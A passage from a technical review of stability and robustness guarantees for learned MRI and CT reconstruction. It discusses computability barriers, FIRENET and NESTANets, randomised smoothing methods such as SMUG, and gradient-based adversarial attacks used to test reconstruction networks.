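The negative theorem concerns networks that reproduce the minimisers of sparse regularisation problems, including the FIRENET objective with equal weights. The training data contain approximations of A and of some measurement vectors y, together with approximate minimisers of the problem defined by the rounded A and y, all with errors as small as the algorithm requests. Colbrook and colleagues first prove that, for every such problem, some network maps the given measurement vectors exactly to minimisers.

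They then fix any whole number K above 2 and any number L of training examples. An infinite class of problems exists, with all the relevant condition numbers at most 1, for which:

- no algorithm can compute a network with K correct digits for every problem in the class, and no randomised algorithm can do so with any fixed probability above ½;
- an algorithm can reach K − 1 digits, but no fixed amount of training data is enough for the whole class;
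- an algorithm can reach K − 2 digits with only L training examples.

"K correct digits" means an error of at most 10⁻ᴷ. The theorem is about one algorithm handling a whole class of problems, so it does not rule out a good network for any single problem.

A two-pixel example shows how such an obstacle can arise. Suppose the problem is to minimise |x₁| + |x₂| subject to x₁ + ax₂ = 1. If a is slightly below 1, the solution is (1, 0), and if it is slightly above 1, the solution is close to (0, 1). At a = 1, every point on the segment between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is a solution. An algorithm that receives a as 1.000… must stop after reading finitely many digits, when a could still be on either side of 1. Its output is therefore about 0.7 or more from at least one of the two possible solutions.

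Colbrook and colleagues demonstrated the barrier on problems with 20 unknowns and 19 measurements. They compared FIRENET with LISTA, an unrolled sparse solver with trained weights, using 8,000 training samples.

| K | Error needed for K digits | LISTA error | FIRENET error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0030 | 0.0026 |
| 6 | 0.000001 | 0.0000030 | 0.0000015 |

Reducing the rounding error of the inputs from 2⁻¹⁰ to 2⁻³⁰ hardly changed the results. Both networks reached K − 1 digits but not K, as the theorem predicts.

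FIRENET's failure here does not contradict its guarantee, which assumes the null space property. The two-pixel example violates that property because the null space contains a multiple of (a, −1), and the larger entry can never be at most ρ < 1 times the smaller one. Also, the guarantee bounds the distance to the true image, down to a floor set by noise and imperfect sparsity, whereas the negative theorem concerns computing a minimiser to K digits. If several minimisers all lie within this floor of the true image, any of them satisfies the guarantee.

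The theorem is weak evidence about why trained MRI networks are unstable, because it does not show that ordinary MRI training belongs to one of these classes. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) proves a similar result for classification. For many simple problems, training with a fixed architecture gives an inaccurate or unstable network, even though an accurate and stable one exists.

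Boche, Fono and Kutyniok derive a related barrier for finite-dimensional inverse problems in *Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware* (2022). They consider it highly unlikely, but not impossible, that a completely new approach could circumvent it. The barrier depends on the type of computer. In *Inverse Problems are Solvable on Real Number Signal Processing Hardware* (2022), they show that an idealised machine that calculates with exact real numbers can solve these problems, but no such machine currently exists.

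A real-number machine could compare a with 1 exactly in the two-pixel example if it knew a exactly. Colbrook and colleagues' barrier still applies to such machines because their algorithms receive only approximations of A and y. A hospital also has only approximations, so better hardware alone would not remove the barrier.

*Computability of Optimizers* (2023) proves that, for a certain shallow architecture, no algorithm can find weights that perfectly minimise the training loss. However, a network with weights quite different from these may still compute nearly the same function, so the result does not rule out accurate reconstruction.

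### NESTANets

Neyra-Nesterenko and Adcock extend the approach beyond Haar wavelets, which they call a relatively poor choice for images. Their W can produce more coefficients than the image has pixels. In their experiments, W combines Haar wavelets with the brightness differences used in total variation. Some commercial MRI scanners use the same combination.

NESTANet unrolls a solver called NESTA, which minimises ‖Wx‖₁ among images that agree with the data to within η. The absolute value has a corner at zero, so NESTA replaces it with a parabola within a distance μ of zero and then takes accelerated gradient steps. After n iterations from a starting image z₀, the error is at most

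ζ + c₁Mμ/(2√s) + 2c₁β‖x − z₀‖² / (μ(n + 1)²√s)

where ζ is the recovery bound C₁σₛ(Wx)/√s + C₂η, M is the number of coefficients and β is the square of the norm of W. A large μ makes the smoothing error large, and a small μ slows convergence.

Restarts resolve this conflict by reducing μ along with the error. If the current error is at most ε, setting μ proportional to ε and running a fixed number of iterations makes each of the last two terms at most rε/2, for any chosen r below 1. The new error is then at most rε + ζ. Over repeated restarts, this bound approaches ζ/(1 − r), which at r = ¼ is a third higher than the recovery bound ζ.

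In a test with 15% of the Fourier samples, the network ran 15 rounds of 33 iterations on an artificial image that was almost exactly sparse. For random noise with norms from 0.0001 to 1, the final error was about equal to the noise norm. With ρ = ½ and γ = √2, the theoretical error bound would be 26 times the noise norm. The bound may therefore be very conservative, although random noise is not the worst case.

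Neyra-Nesterenko and Adcock also attacked a smaller network on one brain image with 25% of the samples. For each of four perturbation limits, they ran 400 searches of 150 steps. At the largest limit, which was 1,000 times the noise budget of 0.01, the perturbations caused only minor artefacts along edges.

However, the networks in these experiments do not meet the conditions of the theorem, so their good results are evidence for the algorithm but are not covered by its guarantee. With the published settings, r = ¼ and β = 21, the theorem requires 2c₁√(βM/s)/r iterations per run, rounded up. Since c₁ is above 1 and M is at least s, this is always at least 37, but the tests used 33 and 17. With ρ = ½ and 5% of the coefficients non-zero, the theorem would require 738 iterations per run, each taking five layers.

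The construction also requires AAᴴ to be a multiple of the identity. Single-coil MRI satisfies this, but multi-coil MRI and CT generally do not. NESTA itself can handle other operators if their singular value decomposition is available, but it must then solve a nonlinear equation at every iteration, and it is unclear how to write that step as a network.

### Restarting with unknown constants

The restart schedules of both networks depend on constants that are hard to compute. If ρ and γ are unknown, FIRENET can run a grid of values in parallel and keep the result with the lowest objective value. This makes the network wider but preserves the exponential convergence.

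*Computational Complexity versus Statistical Performance on Sparse Recovery Problems* (2015) describes an earlier scheme that similarly runs several schedules with different numbers of inner iterations. At least one schedule achieves a guaranteed precision if the total budget is large enough.

Restarts rely on an inequality called approximate sharpness, which says that the distance to the solution is at most a constant times the excess in the objective plus a fixed error. In *On the Barriers of Deep Learning, Approximate Sharpness, and Smale's 18th Problem*, Colbrook presents WARPd, which applies restarts to general inverse problems with this property. *Restarts subject to approximate sharpness* (2023) adds a search over the unknown constants and proves the same convergence rate as if they were known. It also permits solvers whose intermediate images violate the constraints.

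These searches make the method easier to run but do not produce a numerical certificate. Certifying that the error is at most 2, for example, still requires numerical values for ρ, γ and the distance from sparsity.

### Checking the property for a real sampling pattern

Colbrook and colleagues prove the null space property for random sampling patterns, because checking it directly would mean testing every set of s coefficients, which is impossible for images of realistic size. For Fourier sampling with Haar wavelets, a suitable random choice of individual frequencies gives ρ = ½ and γ = √2 with high probability, provided the number of samples is at least s times a logarithmic factor. Each frequency band needs samples roughly in proportion to the sparsity limit at the matching wavelet scale, so the centre of k-space needs the densest sampling.

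The probability is over the draw of the sampling pattern, so a hospital that draws one pattern and uses it for every patient would not know whether that pattern is a good one.

The logarithmic factor is also very large in the earlier paper by Colbrook and colleagues, who give it as 2r² log(m) log²(rs) for two-dimensional images with r wavelet scales, plus a small term for the failure probability. For a 512 × 512 image with m = 65,536 samples and s = 10,000 non-zero coefficients, it is about 234,000. The condition requires a number of samples on the order of this factor times s, which is far more than the 262,144 that exist. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the property may hold with far fewer samples, though the proof does not cover that case.

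The property provably fails at useful sparsity levels for the fastMRI patterns, which skip whole lines of k-space. In the running example, a Fourier transform along the fully sampled direction separates the problem into 320 image columns, each with 320 pixels and 80 measurements. An image that is black except for 81 neighbouring pixels in one column gives 81 unknowns but only 80 equations, so some non-zero image of this kind has measurements that are all zero. Its six-level Haar transform has at most 261 non-zero coefficients, only about 0.25% of the total, so no constants ρ and γ can satisfy the property for s of 261 or more.

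That image is a thin streak that looks nothing like anatomy, so the failure does not show that compressed sensing performs badly on knees. It does rule out this form of guarantee. Three-dimensional MRI scans can skip individual points in two directions, which is closer to the patterns in the theorem.

NESTANets has a similar gap. Neyra-Nesterenko and Adcock sketch a random pattern that should satisfy the property for wavelets combined with brightness differences, but leave the proof to a later paper.

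### The size of the constants and the cost in image quality

If the null space property did hold for a four-fold pattern in the running example, the constants for γ = √2 would be those in the next table. The table also gives the reconstruction error that the noise term allows when a structured measurement error has norm 0.18. At four-fold acceleration, NESTANets scales A in a way that doubles the measurements and their errors, which the last column takes into account.

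| ρ | C₁ | C₂ | Error allowed for a structured error of 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.2 | 12.3 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 9.0 | 19.8 | 7.1 |
| 0.75 | 24.5 | 42.4 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 72 | 110 | 40 |

Every value in the last column is several times the lesion's norm of 0.5. For thermal noise with a norm of 2.26, the bound at ρ = 0.5 is about 90, close to the error of 96 that a completely black image would have.

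The sparsity term can be just as large. If the 10,000 largest of the 102,400 coefficients count as non-zero and the others average only 0.01 in size, then σₛ(Wx)/√s is 9.2, and multiplying by C₁ = 9 gives a term of 83. The bound is therefore nearly useless for this image even without noise. It becomes useful for images that are almost exactly sparse, such as the artificial one in the NESTANets test.

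Sparse models also reduce accuracy. The main texts on FIRENET and NESTANets do not compare average PSNR with that of trained networks on a set of patient scans. As a rough indication, total variation, a related sparsity-based method, scored well below both the convex-ridge regulariser and DnCNN in the single-coil knee tests of Goujon and colleagues. FIRENET's Haar wavelets are unlikely to reduce that gap, although combining wavelets with brightness differences might.

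Learning the filters or weights could improve the images, but the proofs would then have to cover the learned values. Neyra-Nesterenko and Adcock consider it a significant open problem to combine learning with these guarantees and still outperform the best conventional methods.

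## Averaging the network over random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a bound for any network without analysing its weights. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each copy and averages the outputs. Two nearby inputs have almost the same distribution of noisy copies, so their averages cannot differ much. However, the bound is small only if the noise is strong. The MRI networks that use smoothing add far too little noise for their published theorem to guarantee anything useful.

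### From class labels to images

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight certificate for image classifiers. Their smoothed classifier returns the label that the network gives most often to noisy copies of a picture. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ in every pixel, and the two most frequent labels have probabilities p₁ and p₂. No perturbation of norm below

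(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can then change the label, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, this radius is 1.28σ. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the method produced a classifier that was provably correct on 49% of test pictures for every perturbation of norm below 0.5.

A reconstructed image has no label to keep constant, and almost any change in the data alters the image slightly. Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, note that it is not obvious what a robustness guarantee should mean for such outputs. The natural choice is a limit on how much the image can change. But the proof for labels relies on probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1 whatever the size of the image. Applied to images, the same argument gives a bound that grows with the largest possible norm of the image, which grows with the square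 root of the number of pixels.

### The bound for networks with limited outputs

For a reconstruction map f, the smoothed map is

g(y) = E[f(y + ξ)]

where E denotes the average over Gaussian noise ξ, and σ is the standard deviation of each of its components. Let M be twice the largest norm that an output of f can have. If p is the probability density of the noise, then

g(y) − g(y + e) = ∫ f(v) [p(v − y) − p(v − y − e)] dv

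The norm of f(v) is at most M/2, so the norm of the left-hand side is at most M/2 times the integral of |p(v − y) − p(v − y − e)|. This integral measures how little two identical bell curves overlap when their centres are ‖e‖ apart. It equals 2(2Φ(‖e‖/(2σ)) − 1), which is at most 2‖e‖/(√(2π)σ). Therefore

‖g(y) − g(y + e)‖ ≤ M/(√(2π)σ) · ‖e‖

Liang and colleagues prove this inequality as a lemma. It holds for every y and for every f whose output stays within the limit. No smaller constant would work for all such f, because a network that outputs an image b on one side of a plane and −b on the other, with ‖b‖ = M/2, reaches equality at the plane.

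In the running MRI example, an image whose 102,400 pixels all equal 1 has a norm of 320, so M can be 640. The Lipschitz constant is then at most 255/σ. If σ equals the scanner's noise level of 0.01, this bound is about 25,500. Lowering the bound to 5 would require σ = 51, which is 51 times the maximum pixel value.

The inequality also applies only to the exact average. As *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) explains, computing that average exactly is often infeasible for a neural network, so programs average its outputs on a finite number of noisy copies of the input. If a program reuses the same ten noise vectors for every scan, its output is the mean of ten shifted copies of f and can jump wherever one of them jumps. If it draws new noise each time, two runs on the same scan give different images. A certificate must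 include a bound on this sampling error.

### Smoothing the whole network or every step

End-to-end smoothing treats the whole reconstruction network as f. For MoDL, it runs all the iterations on each noisy copy and averages the final images. Liang and colleagues point out that MoDL's output has no fixed limit, because the data-consistency step lets the image grow with the measurements. The proof therefore covers end-to-end smoothing of MoDL only if the program also limits the size of the output.

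Li, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *SMUG*, instead smooth the denoiser D inside every MoDL iteration:

zₙ = E[D(xₙ + ξ)]

The usual data-consistency step follows. Smoothed unrolling (SMUG) adds noise to the intermediate images, not to the measurements. Li and colleagues also tested a version called SMUGv0, which averages the result of the whole iteration, including data consistency.

SMUG is trained in two stages. In the first, D learns to remove noise added to clean images. The second trains the complete network with the usual reconstruction error and a stability loss. For every iteration, the stability loss penalises the squared distance between D(xₙ + ξ) and D(t), where t is the true image. This trains the denoiser to give nearly the same output for noisy intermediate images as for the true one.

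A plain average can blur fine structure, so Liang and colleagues developed Weighted SMUG, in which a small second network weights each noisy copy before averaging. In a check on five scans, copies with lower denoising error generally received higher weights. The lemma does not directly cover this version because a perturbation can also change the weights. A proof would require a positive lower limit on the average weight.

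### What SMUG's theorem guarantees

SMUG's stability theorem follows the same recursion as the bound for unrolled networks, with the lemma supplying the denoiser's Lipschitz constant. It states that a measurement error e changes the image after n iterations by at most Cₙ‖e‖, where

Cₙ = α‖A‖ (1 − qⁿ)/(1 − q) + ‖A‖qⁿ

q = Mα/(√(2π)σ)

α = ‖(AᴴA + I)⁻¹‖

Here M is twice the largest norm of the denoiser's output, and the data-consistency weight λ is 1, as in the experiments. The theorem's only assumption about the denoiser is that this norm is bounded, which clipping the pixel values would ensure.

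If A has a null space, α is exactly 1, because (AᴴA + I)⁻¹ leaves null-space changes as they are. With ‖A‖ = 1, the constant becomes

Cₙ = 1 + q + q² + … + qⁿ

The bound stays finite as the number of iterations grows only if q is below 1, which for M = 640 requires σ above 255. Liang and colleagues write that the bound decreases with more iterations when σ is large, but this can happen only if α is below 1, which requires that there be no null space. An undersampled single-coil scan has a null space, so every extra iteration raises the bound.

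Li and colleagues used σ = 0.01 and ten noisy copies for all their smoothed networks. Liang and colleagues reported the same values for end-to-end smoothing and varied σ in a separate experiment. The next table applies the theorem to eight iterations at σ = 0.01, with different limits on the norm of the denoiser's output. The limit of 96 is the image norm in the running example, where the root-mean-square brightness is 0.3. The last row accounts for the scaling that Liang and colleagues used, which keeps the real and imaginary parts of the k-space data between −1 and 1. If the example image has a mean brightness of 0.25, its largest k-space sample is 80, and dividing by 80 reduces the norm from 96 to 1.2.

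| Limit on output norm | M | σ must exceed | q at σ = 0.01 | C₈ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 640 | 255 | 25,500 | 2 × 10³⁵ |
| 96 | 192 | 77 | 7,660 | 1 × 10³¹ |
| 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.96 | 96 | 7 × 10¹⁵ |

The bound is vacuous in every row. Rescaling cannot help, because the required σ is always 255 times the root-mean-square pixel value at the limit, and noise that strong would hide any anatomy.

A trivial argument gives a much better bound. The last denoiser output can change by at most M, so the final image can change by at most M + ‖e‖/2. In the first row, the theorem improves on this only for perturbations with norm below about 4 × 10⁻³³, far below a computer's rounding error.

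Smoothing preserves any Lipschitz bound the denoiser already has, since an average of maps with constant d also has a constant of at most d. Given a proof that d ≤ 2, the recursion for single-coil MoDL gives a constant of about 380 for eight iterations with λ = 1. This bound is still large, and it comes from the denoiser rather than the smoothing.

### Robustness in the MRI tests

The experiments show a clear benefit that the theorem does not explain. The next table gives average PSNR in decibels for 64 fastMRI test images. Li and colleagues tested MoDL, and Liang and colleagues tested VarNet, an unrolled network that updates the k-space data. The attacks used projected gradient descent (PGD), a step-by-step search for the most damaging perturbation. The two studies used different attack limits and data, so only rows with the same base network are comparable.

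| Network | No perturbation | Random noise | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoDL | 29.73 | 28.70 | 22.91 |
| MoDL, end-to-end smoothing | 29.82 | 29.08 | 23.69 |
| MoDL, SMUGv0 | 28.72 | 28.61 | 25.99 |
| MoDL, SMUG | 29.39 | 29.23 | 26.78 |
| VarNet | 32.83 | 30.15 | 23.78 |
| VarNet, end-to-end smoothing | 32.58 | 30.67 | 24.56 |
| VarNet, SMUG | 32.64 | 31.24 | 27.85 |
| VarNet, Weighted SMUG | 32.78 | 31.43 | 28.26 |

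SMUG gains about 4 dB under attack and loses 0.2 to 0.3 dB on clean data. End-to-end smoothing gains only 0.8 dB. However, end-to-end smoothing with clipped outputs has the stronger theoretical guarantee, with a proven constant of 25,500 at σ = 0.01, compared with about 10³⁵ for SMUG.

SMUG's results for MoDL are less favourable when measured by structural similarity (SSIM). Under attack, SMUG raised the SSIM only from 0.729 to 0.737, while end-to-end smoothing raised it to 0.763. For VarNet, SMUG raised it from 0.742 to 0.821.

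The PSNR values for MoDL also give a rough lower limit on sensitivity. Li and colleagues changed each component of the zero-filled image by at most 0.004, so the perturbation's norm was at most 1.81. For an image with a peak of 1 and the average scores in the table, the attack raised the norm of SMUG's error from 10.9 to 14.7. The output therefore moved by at least 3.8, about twice the maximum norm of the perturbation. The corresponding factor for unsmoothed MoDL is about 7. SMUG's constant is therefore at least about 2, and the theorem shows that it is at most about 10³⁵.

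Part of SMUG's robustness comes from its training. When Liang and colleagues replaced D(t) in the stability loss with the true image t, robustness fell. The smoothing noise also matters. As they increased σ, the change caused by an attack kept shrinking, while accuracy improved at first and then declined.

Liang and colleagues also compared SMUG with other defences on fastMRI brain scans at four-fold acceleration and knee scans at four- and eight-fold acceleration, using 3,000 training scans for each anatomy. Their PGD attack took ten steps and could change each real or imaginary part of the data by up to 2% of the largest k-space value. Weighted SMUG had the highest average PSNR both under attack and with random noise. Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked data, was about as robust as SMUG on the brain scans but lost much more accuracy on clean data.

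Score-MRI, a diffusion model that builds an image by removing noise in 150 steps, was only slightly less robust to attacks than SMUG on the brain scans. It took nearly 5 minutes per scan, compared with about 25 seconds for SMUG. On knee scans at four-fold acceleration, Weighted SMUG beat both Score-MRI and adversarial training by more than 1 dB under this attack.

The smoothed networks were also more robust to changes in the scan or the program. When networks trained at four-fold acceleration were tested on data at two- to eight-fold acceleration, SMUG and Weighted SMUG did best at every new setting except two-fold, where Score-MRI was more resilient. The smoothed networks also remained stable with 1 to 16 iterations, although they were trained with 8. The theorem covers only additive measurement errors, so it does not guarantee either kind of robustness.

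### Center smoothing

The bound with M is loose because it allows for a network whose output jumps across its whole range. A certificate for one scan can instead use the network's outputs near that scan. Kumar and Goldstein's center smoothing returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs. A few extreme outputs do not move this centre, so the method needs no limit on the output.

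Suppose a ball of radius R around the centre contains more than half of the noisy outputs for the recorded data, and also for every perturbation of the data with norm up to ε. For any such perturbation, the smallest ball containing at least half of the outputs has radius at most R. It must overlap the first ball, because the probabilities of the two balls sum to more than 1. The two centres are therefore at most 2R apart.

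The program cannot try every perturbation, so it uses Cohen and colleagues' result. If a ball contains a fraction Φ(Φ⁻¹(½ + Δ) + ε/σ) of the outputs for the recorded data, it contains at least ½ + Δ of the outputs after any perturbation of norm ε, where Δ is a small margin for sampling error. With Δ = 0.05, the ball must contain 87% of the outputs for ε = σ and 98.3% for ε = 2σ. Finding the exact centre is often too hard, so the basic method picks the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others. This raises the certified distance from 2R to 3R.

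The method works with any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, which could include a distance restricted to one region of the image, but its certificates are very loose for large images. In the running example, zero-filled reconstruction has a true Lipschitz constant of 1. At σ = 0.01, the noise in each output has a norm of about 2.26, two noisy outputs are about 3.2 apart, and the certified distance is 9.6. For ε = 2σ, a perturbation has a norm of at most 0.02, so it can move the true average by at most 0.02. The certified distance is nearly 500 times larger than that.

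With ε = 2σ, covering the structured-error budget of 0.18 requires σ = 0.09. The certified distance then rises to 86, close to the norm of the whole image. Even when measured only within the 5 × 5 lesion region, it is more than 1.3, compared with the lesion's norm of 0.5. If a network removed most of the added noise, its outputs would be less scattered and the bound would be smaller.

In their test closest to medical imaging, Kumar and Goldstein reconstructed MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 pictures (32 × 32 pixels in colour) from 256 random linear measurements and added the perturbation to the measurements. They certified total variation distance, which compares the brightness differences between neighbouring pixels in two images. They also certified 128 × 128 colour pictures from a generative network, but its input had only 128 numbers.

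### Median smoothing

Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, take the median of a single output number instead of its mean. For a perturbation of norm up to ε, the new median must lie between two percentiles of the original noisy outputs:

Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ)

For ε = σ/2, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. If the outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.01, the median can move by at most 0.005. If we know only that the outputs lie between 0 and 1 and have a mean of 0.5, we can show only that the mean stays between 0.31 and 0.69.

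Chiang and colleagues applied the method to an object detector, which outputs the corner coordinates and labels of boxes around objects in photographs. Adding a denoiser before the detector made the detector's outputs less scattered and tightened the bounds without retraining.

For MRI, the single number could be the image's response to a lesion template, the task-based measure introduced with the robustness requirement. For a linear reconstruction, median smoothing gives the exact worst-case change in this response. In the running example, with zero-filling and a template that has the lesion's shape and norm 1, adding the lesion raises the response by 0.245, because the scan captures 49% of the lesion's squared norm. A perturbation of norm 0.18 can change the response by at most 0.126, so the certificate would prove that no such perturbation can completely cancel the increase from the lesion.

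Choosing σ is difficult. At σ = 0.01, a budget of 0.18 is 18σ, and no feasible number of samples is enough to estimate the percentile Φ(18). The next table gives the smallest number of samples needed to bound the required percentile from above with 99.9% confidence.

| Budget divided by σ | σ for a budget of 0.18 | Smallest number of samples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 | 300 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 5,100 |
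| 4 | 0.045 | 218,000 |

Even the setting in the last row requires noise 4.5 times as strong as the scanner's own, so the network would have to reconstruct well from much noisier data than usual. Certifying each pixel separately would give a bound on the whole image as loose as the one from interval propagation. For zero-filling, the per-pixel limits combine into a bound of 160 times the perturbation's norm.

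*FS-IQA* (Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2025) adds the noise to a network's internal features instead of to the input image. The network outputs one image-quality score. The method uses the network's derivative at the given image to convert the feature noise into an input radius. This conversion is a linear approximation, so the radius isn't a strict certificate.

### Bounds from the variance and the gradient

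Zhang and Frank keep the mean but use more information about the noisy outputs. If their variance is at most C, a perturbation of norm R changes the mean by at most

√C · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1)

This is 1.3√C for R = σ, 7.3√C for R = 2σ and 90√C for R = 3σ, so it is useful only for perturbations not much larger than σ. If G is the norm of the smoothed network's gradient, the limit becomes

√(C − σ²G²) · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²) + RG

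For a linear network, C = σ²G², so the first term vanishes and the bound is exact. Another version also uses the mean and known limits on the output.

The next table gives the average certified radius in their two tests of 100 images each. The comparison method averages the noisy outputs after discarding the highest and lowest ones.

| Method | Digit rotation, within 10° | Age from a face, within 6 years |
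|---|---|---|
| Trimmed average | 0.120 | 0.817 |
| Mean, variance and output limits | 0.090 | 1.651 |
| Same, with gradient | 0.210 | 2.152 |

On the digits, attacks needed perturbations 3.4 times larger than the certified radius, on average, to break the limit. But for 2 of the 100 digits, an attack succeeded inside the certified radius, in one case at 39% of it. Zhang and Frank attribute this to errors in estimating the variance and gradient. Their confidence intervals are strictly valid only as the number of samples tends to infinity. They found the approximation accurate from about 10,000 samples, but the tests used 5,000.

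The variance bound extends to images if C is the largest variance of the noisy outputs in any direction. It then needs no limit on the image norm and does not grow with the number of pixels. For zero-filling, it gives 1.3σ at R = σ, close to the true value, σ. But this variance is very hard to estimate for a 320 × 320 image. Five thousand samples span at most 5,000 of the image's 102,400 dimensions, so they cannot be used to rule out a rare, large change in the others.

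### Sampling cost

SMUG's ten copies are enough to improve image quality, but a certificate needs many more. Liang and colleagues found little further gain in PSNR beyond 10 to 12 copies.

| Method | Output tested | Samples per input | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center smoothing | pictures of up to 3,072 numbers | 1,000,000 | 1% |
| Center smoothing | generated pictures of 49,152 numbers | 10,000 | 1% |
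| Median smoothing of features | one quality score | 2,000 | 0.1% |
| Variance and gradient | one angle or age | 5,000 | 10% |

Kumar and Goldstein needed 1 to 3 minutes per input with small networks on one graphics processor. MRI reconstruction is slower. MoDL took 0.19 seconds per knee slice in the monotone-network tests. At that speed, 5,000 runs one after another would take 16 minutes per slice, and a million would take 53 hours. Processing many copies in parallel would shorten this.

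Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace the certificate for classifiers with a test that takes less computation. They adjust the test on separate images so that it wrongly approves at most a chosen fraction of inputs. On ImageNet, the test itself needed one network run instead of 1,950 and approved 56% of the images, compared with 70% for full smoothing. As with conformal intervals, the limit on errors holds on average over inputs, not for each one.

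## Testing the network by attack, and training against attacks

Attacking a certified network shows how loose its certificate may be. If a proof gives L ≤ 5 and an attack finds a perturbation that the network enlarges by a factor of 2, then L is between 2 and 5, so the proven bound is at most 2.5 times too large. For SMUG, the largest factor found by attack is about 2, and the proven bound is about 10³⁵.

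An attack can also expose an error in a certificate. If the attack finds a ratio above the certified constant, the program violates an assumption of the proof, for example because power iteration underestimated a layer's norm. Zhang and Frank found two such violations among their 100 digits. Attacks can also measure damage that no published certificate covers, such as the loss of a lesion in one region.

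### Projected gradient ascent on the measurements

For a test image x₀ and a budget ε, Genzel and colleagues look for the perturbation e that maximises ‖f(Ax₀ + e) − x₀‖ subject to ‖e‖ ≤ ε. The search has five steps:

1. Draw a random e and scale it to norm ε.
2. Reconstruct an image from Ax₀ + e and compute its squared error.
3. Compute the gradient of that error with respect to e by automatic differentiation, going back through the whole reconstruction program.
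4. Move e a small step along the gradient. If its norm now exceeds ε, scale it back to ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the error stops rising. Then start again from a new random e, and keep the worst result.

To test a stability certificate, the attacker replaces x₀ in the error with the unperturbed reconstruction, as Gandikota and colleagues do. The attack must then start from a random perturbation, because the gradient is zero at e = 0.

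Step 3 needs a lot of memory if the reconstruction takes many iterations. Gradient checkpointing, which Heckel and colleagues describe for training unrolled networks, uses less memory but more computation.

### Attacks that are too weak

A failed attack is evidence of robustness only if the attack was strong. Suppose a linear reconstruction takes the 51,200 numbers of the running MRI example as input and multiplies perturbations by 10 in one direction and by 1 in all others. A random starting perturbation has almost no component in the bad direction, so the ratio of output change to perturbation size starts at 1.00. Gradient ascent on half the squared output change, with a step size of 0.01, raises the ratio to 1.7 after 5 steps and 9.7 after 10. With a step size of 0.001, it reaches only 1.01 after 10 steps, so the reconstruction wrongly appears stable.

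The low-dose CT study by Gandikota and colleagues seems to have underestimated how much damage an attack can do. They attacked each scan separately, with 20 steps and five random starts. They also searched for 500 rounds for a single perturbation to add to all 100 scans. The best separate perturbations should do at least as much damage as the common one, since each separate attack could also use the common one. Yet at the smallest budget, the common perturbation lowered the average PSNR further for all six methods. For total variation, the average fell to 22.9 dB, compared with 25.2 dB under the separate attacks. The separate searches therefore stopped well short of the worst case, and the Lipschitz estimates based on them are probably too low.

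Restarts matter because the error usually has many local maxima, and a single search may end at a minor one.

A perturbation made for one method is also a weak test of another. In the same study, with perturbations limited to 2.5% of the measurements' range, those made for learned primal-dual reduced the U-Net to 25.3 dB, while those made for the U-Net itself reduced it to 12.2 dB. The corresponding figures for total variation were 26.5 and 18.3 dB. If a network averages its output over random noise, the attack must also average the gradient over many noise draws.

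An attack on a fixed-point network must solve a second fixed-point equation to get the gradient, and stopping the solver early can misdirect the attack. Suppose the error in one component of the image halves with each iteration, and the component's final sensitivity to the measurements is 1. Another component keeps 99% of its error in each iteration and has a final sensitivity of 5. If the attack stops solving the gradient equation after ten iterations, it computes sensitivities of 1.0 and 0.48 and puts the perturbation into the first component, although the second is more sensitive.

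### Are learned methods less stable than classical ones?

Antun and colleagues reported in 2020 that networks were unstable while sparsity-based methods were not. Their attack maximised

½‖f(y + Ar) − x‖² − (λ/2)‖r‖²

over image changes r. The second term discourages large changes but does not set a fixed budget. According to Raj and colleagues, the study looked at three kinds of failure: artefacts from tiny perturbations, the loss of small structural details, and instability when the scanner takes more samples.

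Genzel and colleagues object that the study computed perturbations only for the learned methods. A method can look much more stable when tested on perturbations made for another method, as the CT results show. They also object that the study presented its results as pictures instead of measuring how the error grows with the perturbation budget, and that it does not seem to have accounted for noise when training its networks.

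In their own study, they trained more than 25 networks with added noise. They also attacked total variation, by differentiating through its solver. They retuned total variation for each noise level but did not retune the networks. The next table gives relative errors for fastMRI knee images with perturbations of 2.5% of the data norm.

| Method | No noise | Gaussian noise | Worst perturbation found |
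|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 8.39% | 8.65% | 12.96% |
| U-Net | 8.18% | 8.27% | 9.84% |
| Tiramisu (a denser relative of the U-Net) | 7.97% | 8.07% | 10.16% |

The unrolled network did better still, with a worst error of 9.20%. Knee images are not made of flat patches, so the comparison may be unfair to total variation. But the result was similar for one-dimensional signals made of flat pieces, which total variation recovers exactly from noise-free data. With a worst-case perturbation of 0.1%, total variation had an error of 0.32%, against 0.52% for the unrolled network. At 1%, the network had the lower error (1.80% against 3.36%), and at 6% the two were nearly equal.

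These numbers are lower bounds for every method. The one for total variation may be especially low, because the attack used a shortened version of the solver to compute gradients. The networks' advantage would grow if a stronger attack on total variation were found, but a stronger attack on the networks could reverse it.

Genzel and colleagues also applied total variation to the perturbed data that had caused false ellipses in the unrolled network's images, and the same ellipses appeared. The perturbation had added the trace of an ellipse to the data, and both methods reconstructed it. Perturbations made for total variation did not have this effect on the networks.

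In *Measuring robustness in deep learning based compressive sensing* (2021), Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel compared the neural networks U-Net and VarNet with classical methods, including total variation. Both kinds of method were vulnerable to perturbations tailored to them, according to Buğday, Saeys and Peck in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026).

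The CT study found a large difference in the other direction. The next table gives its results when attacks could change each measurement by at most 1% of the measurements' range. The last two columns are for attacks on a small region around a lung nodule.

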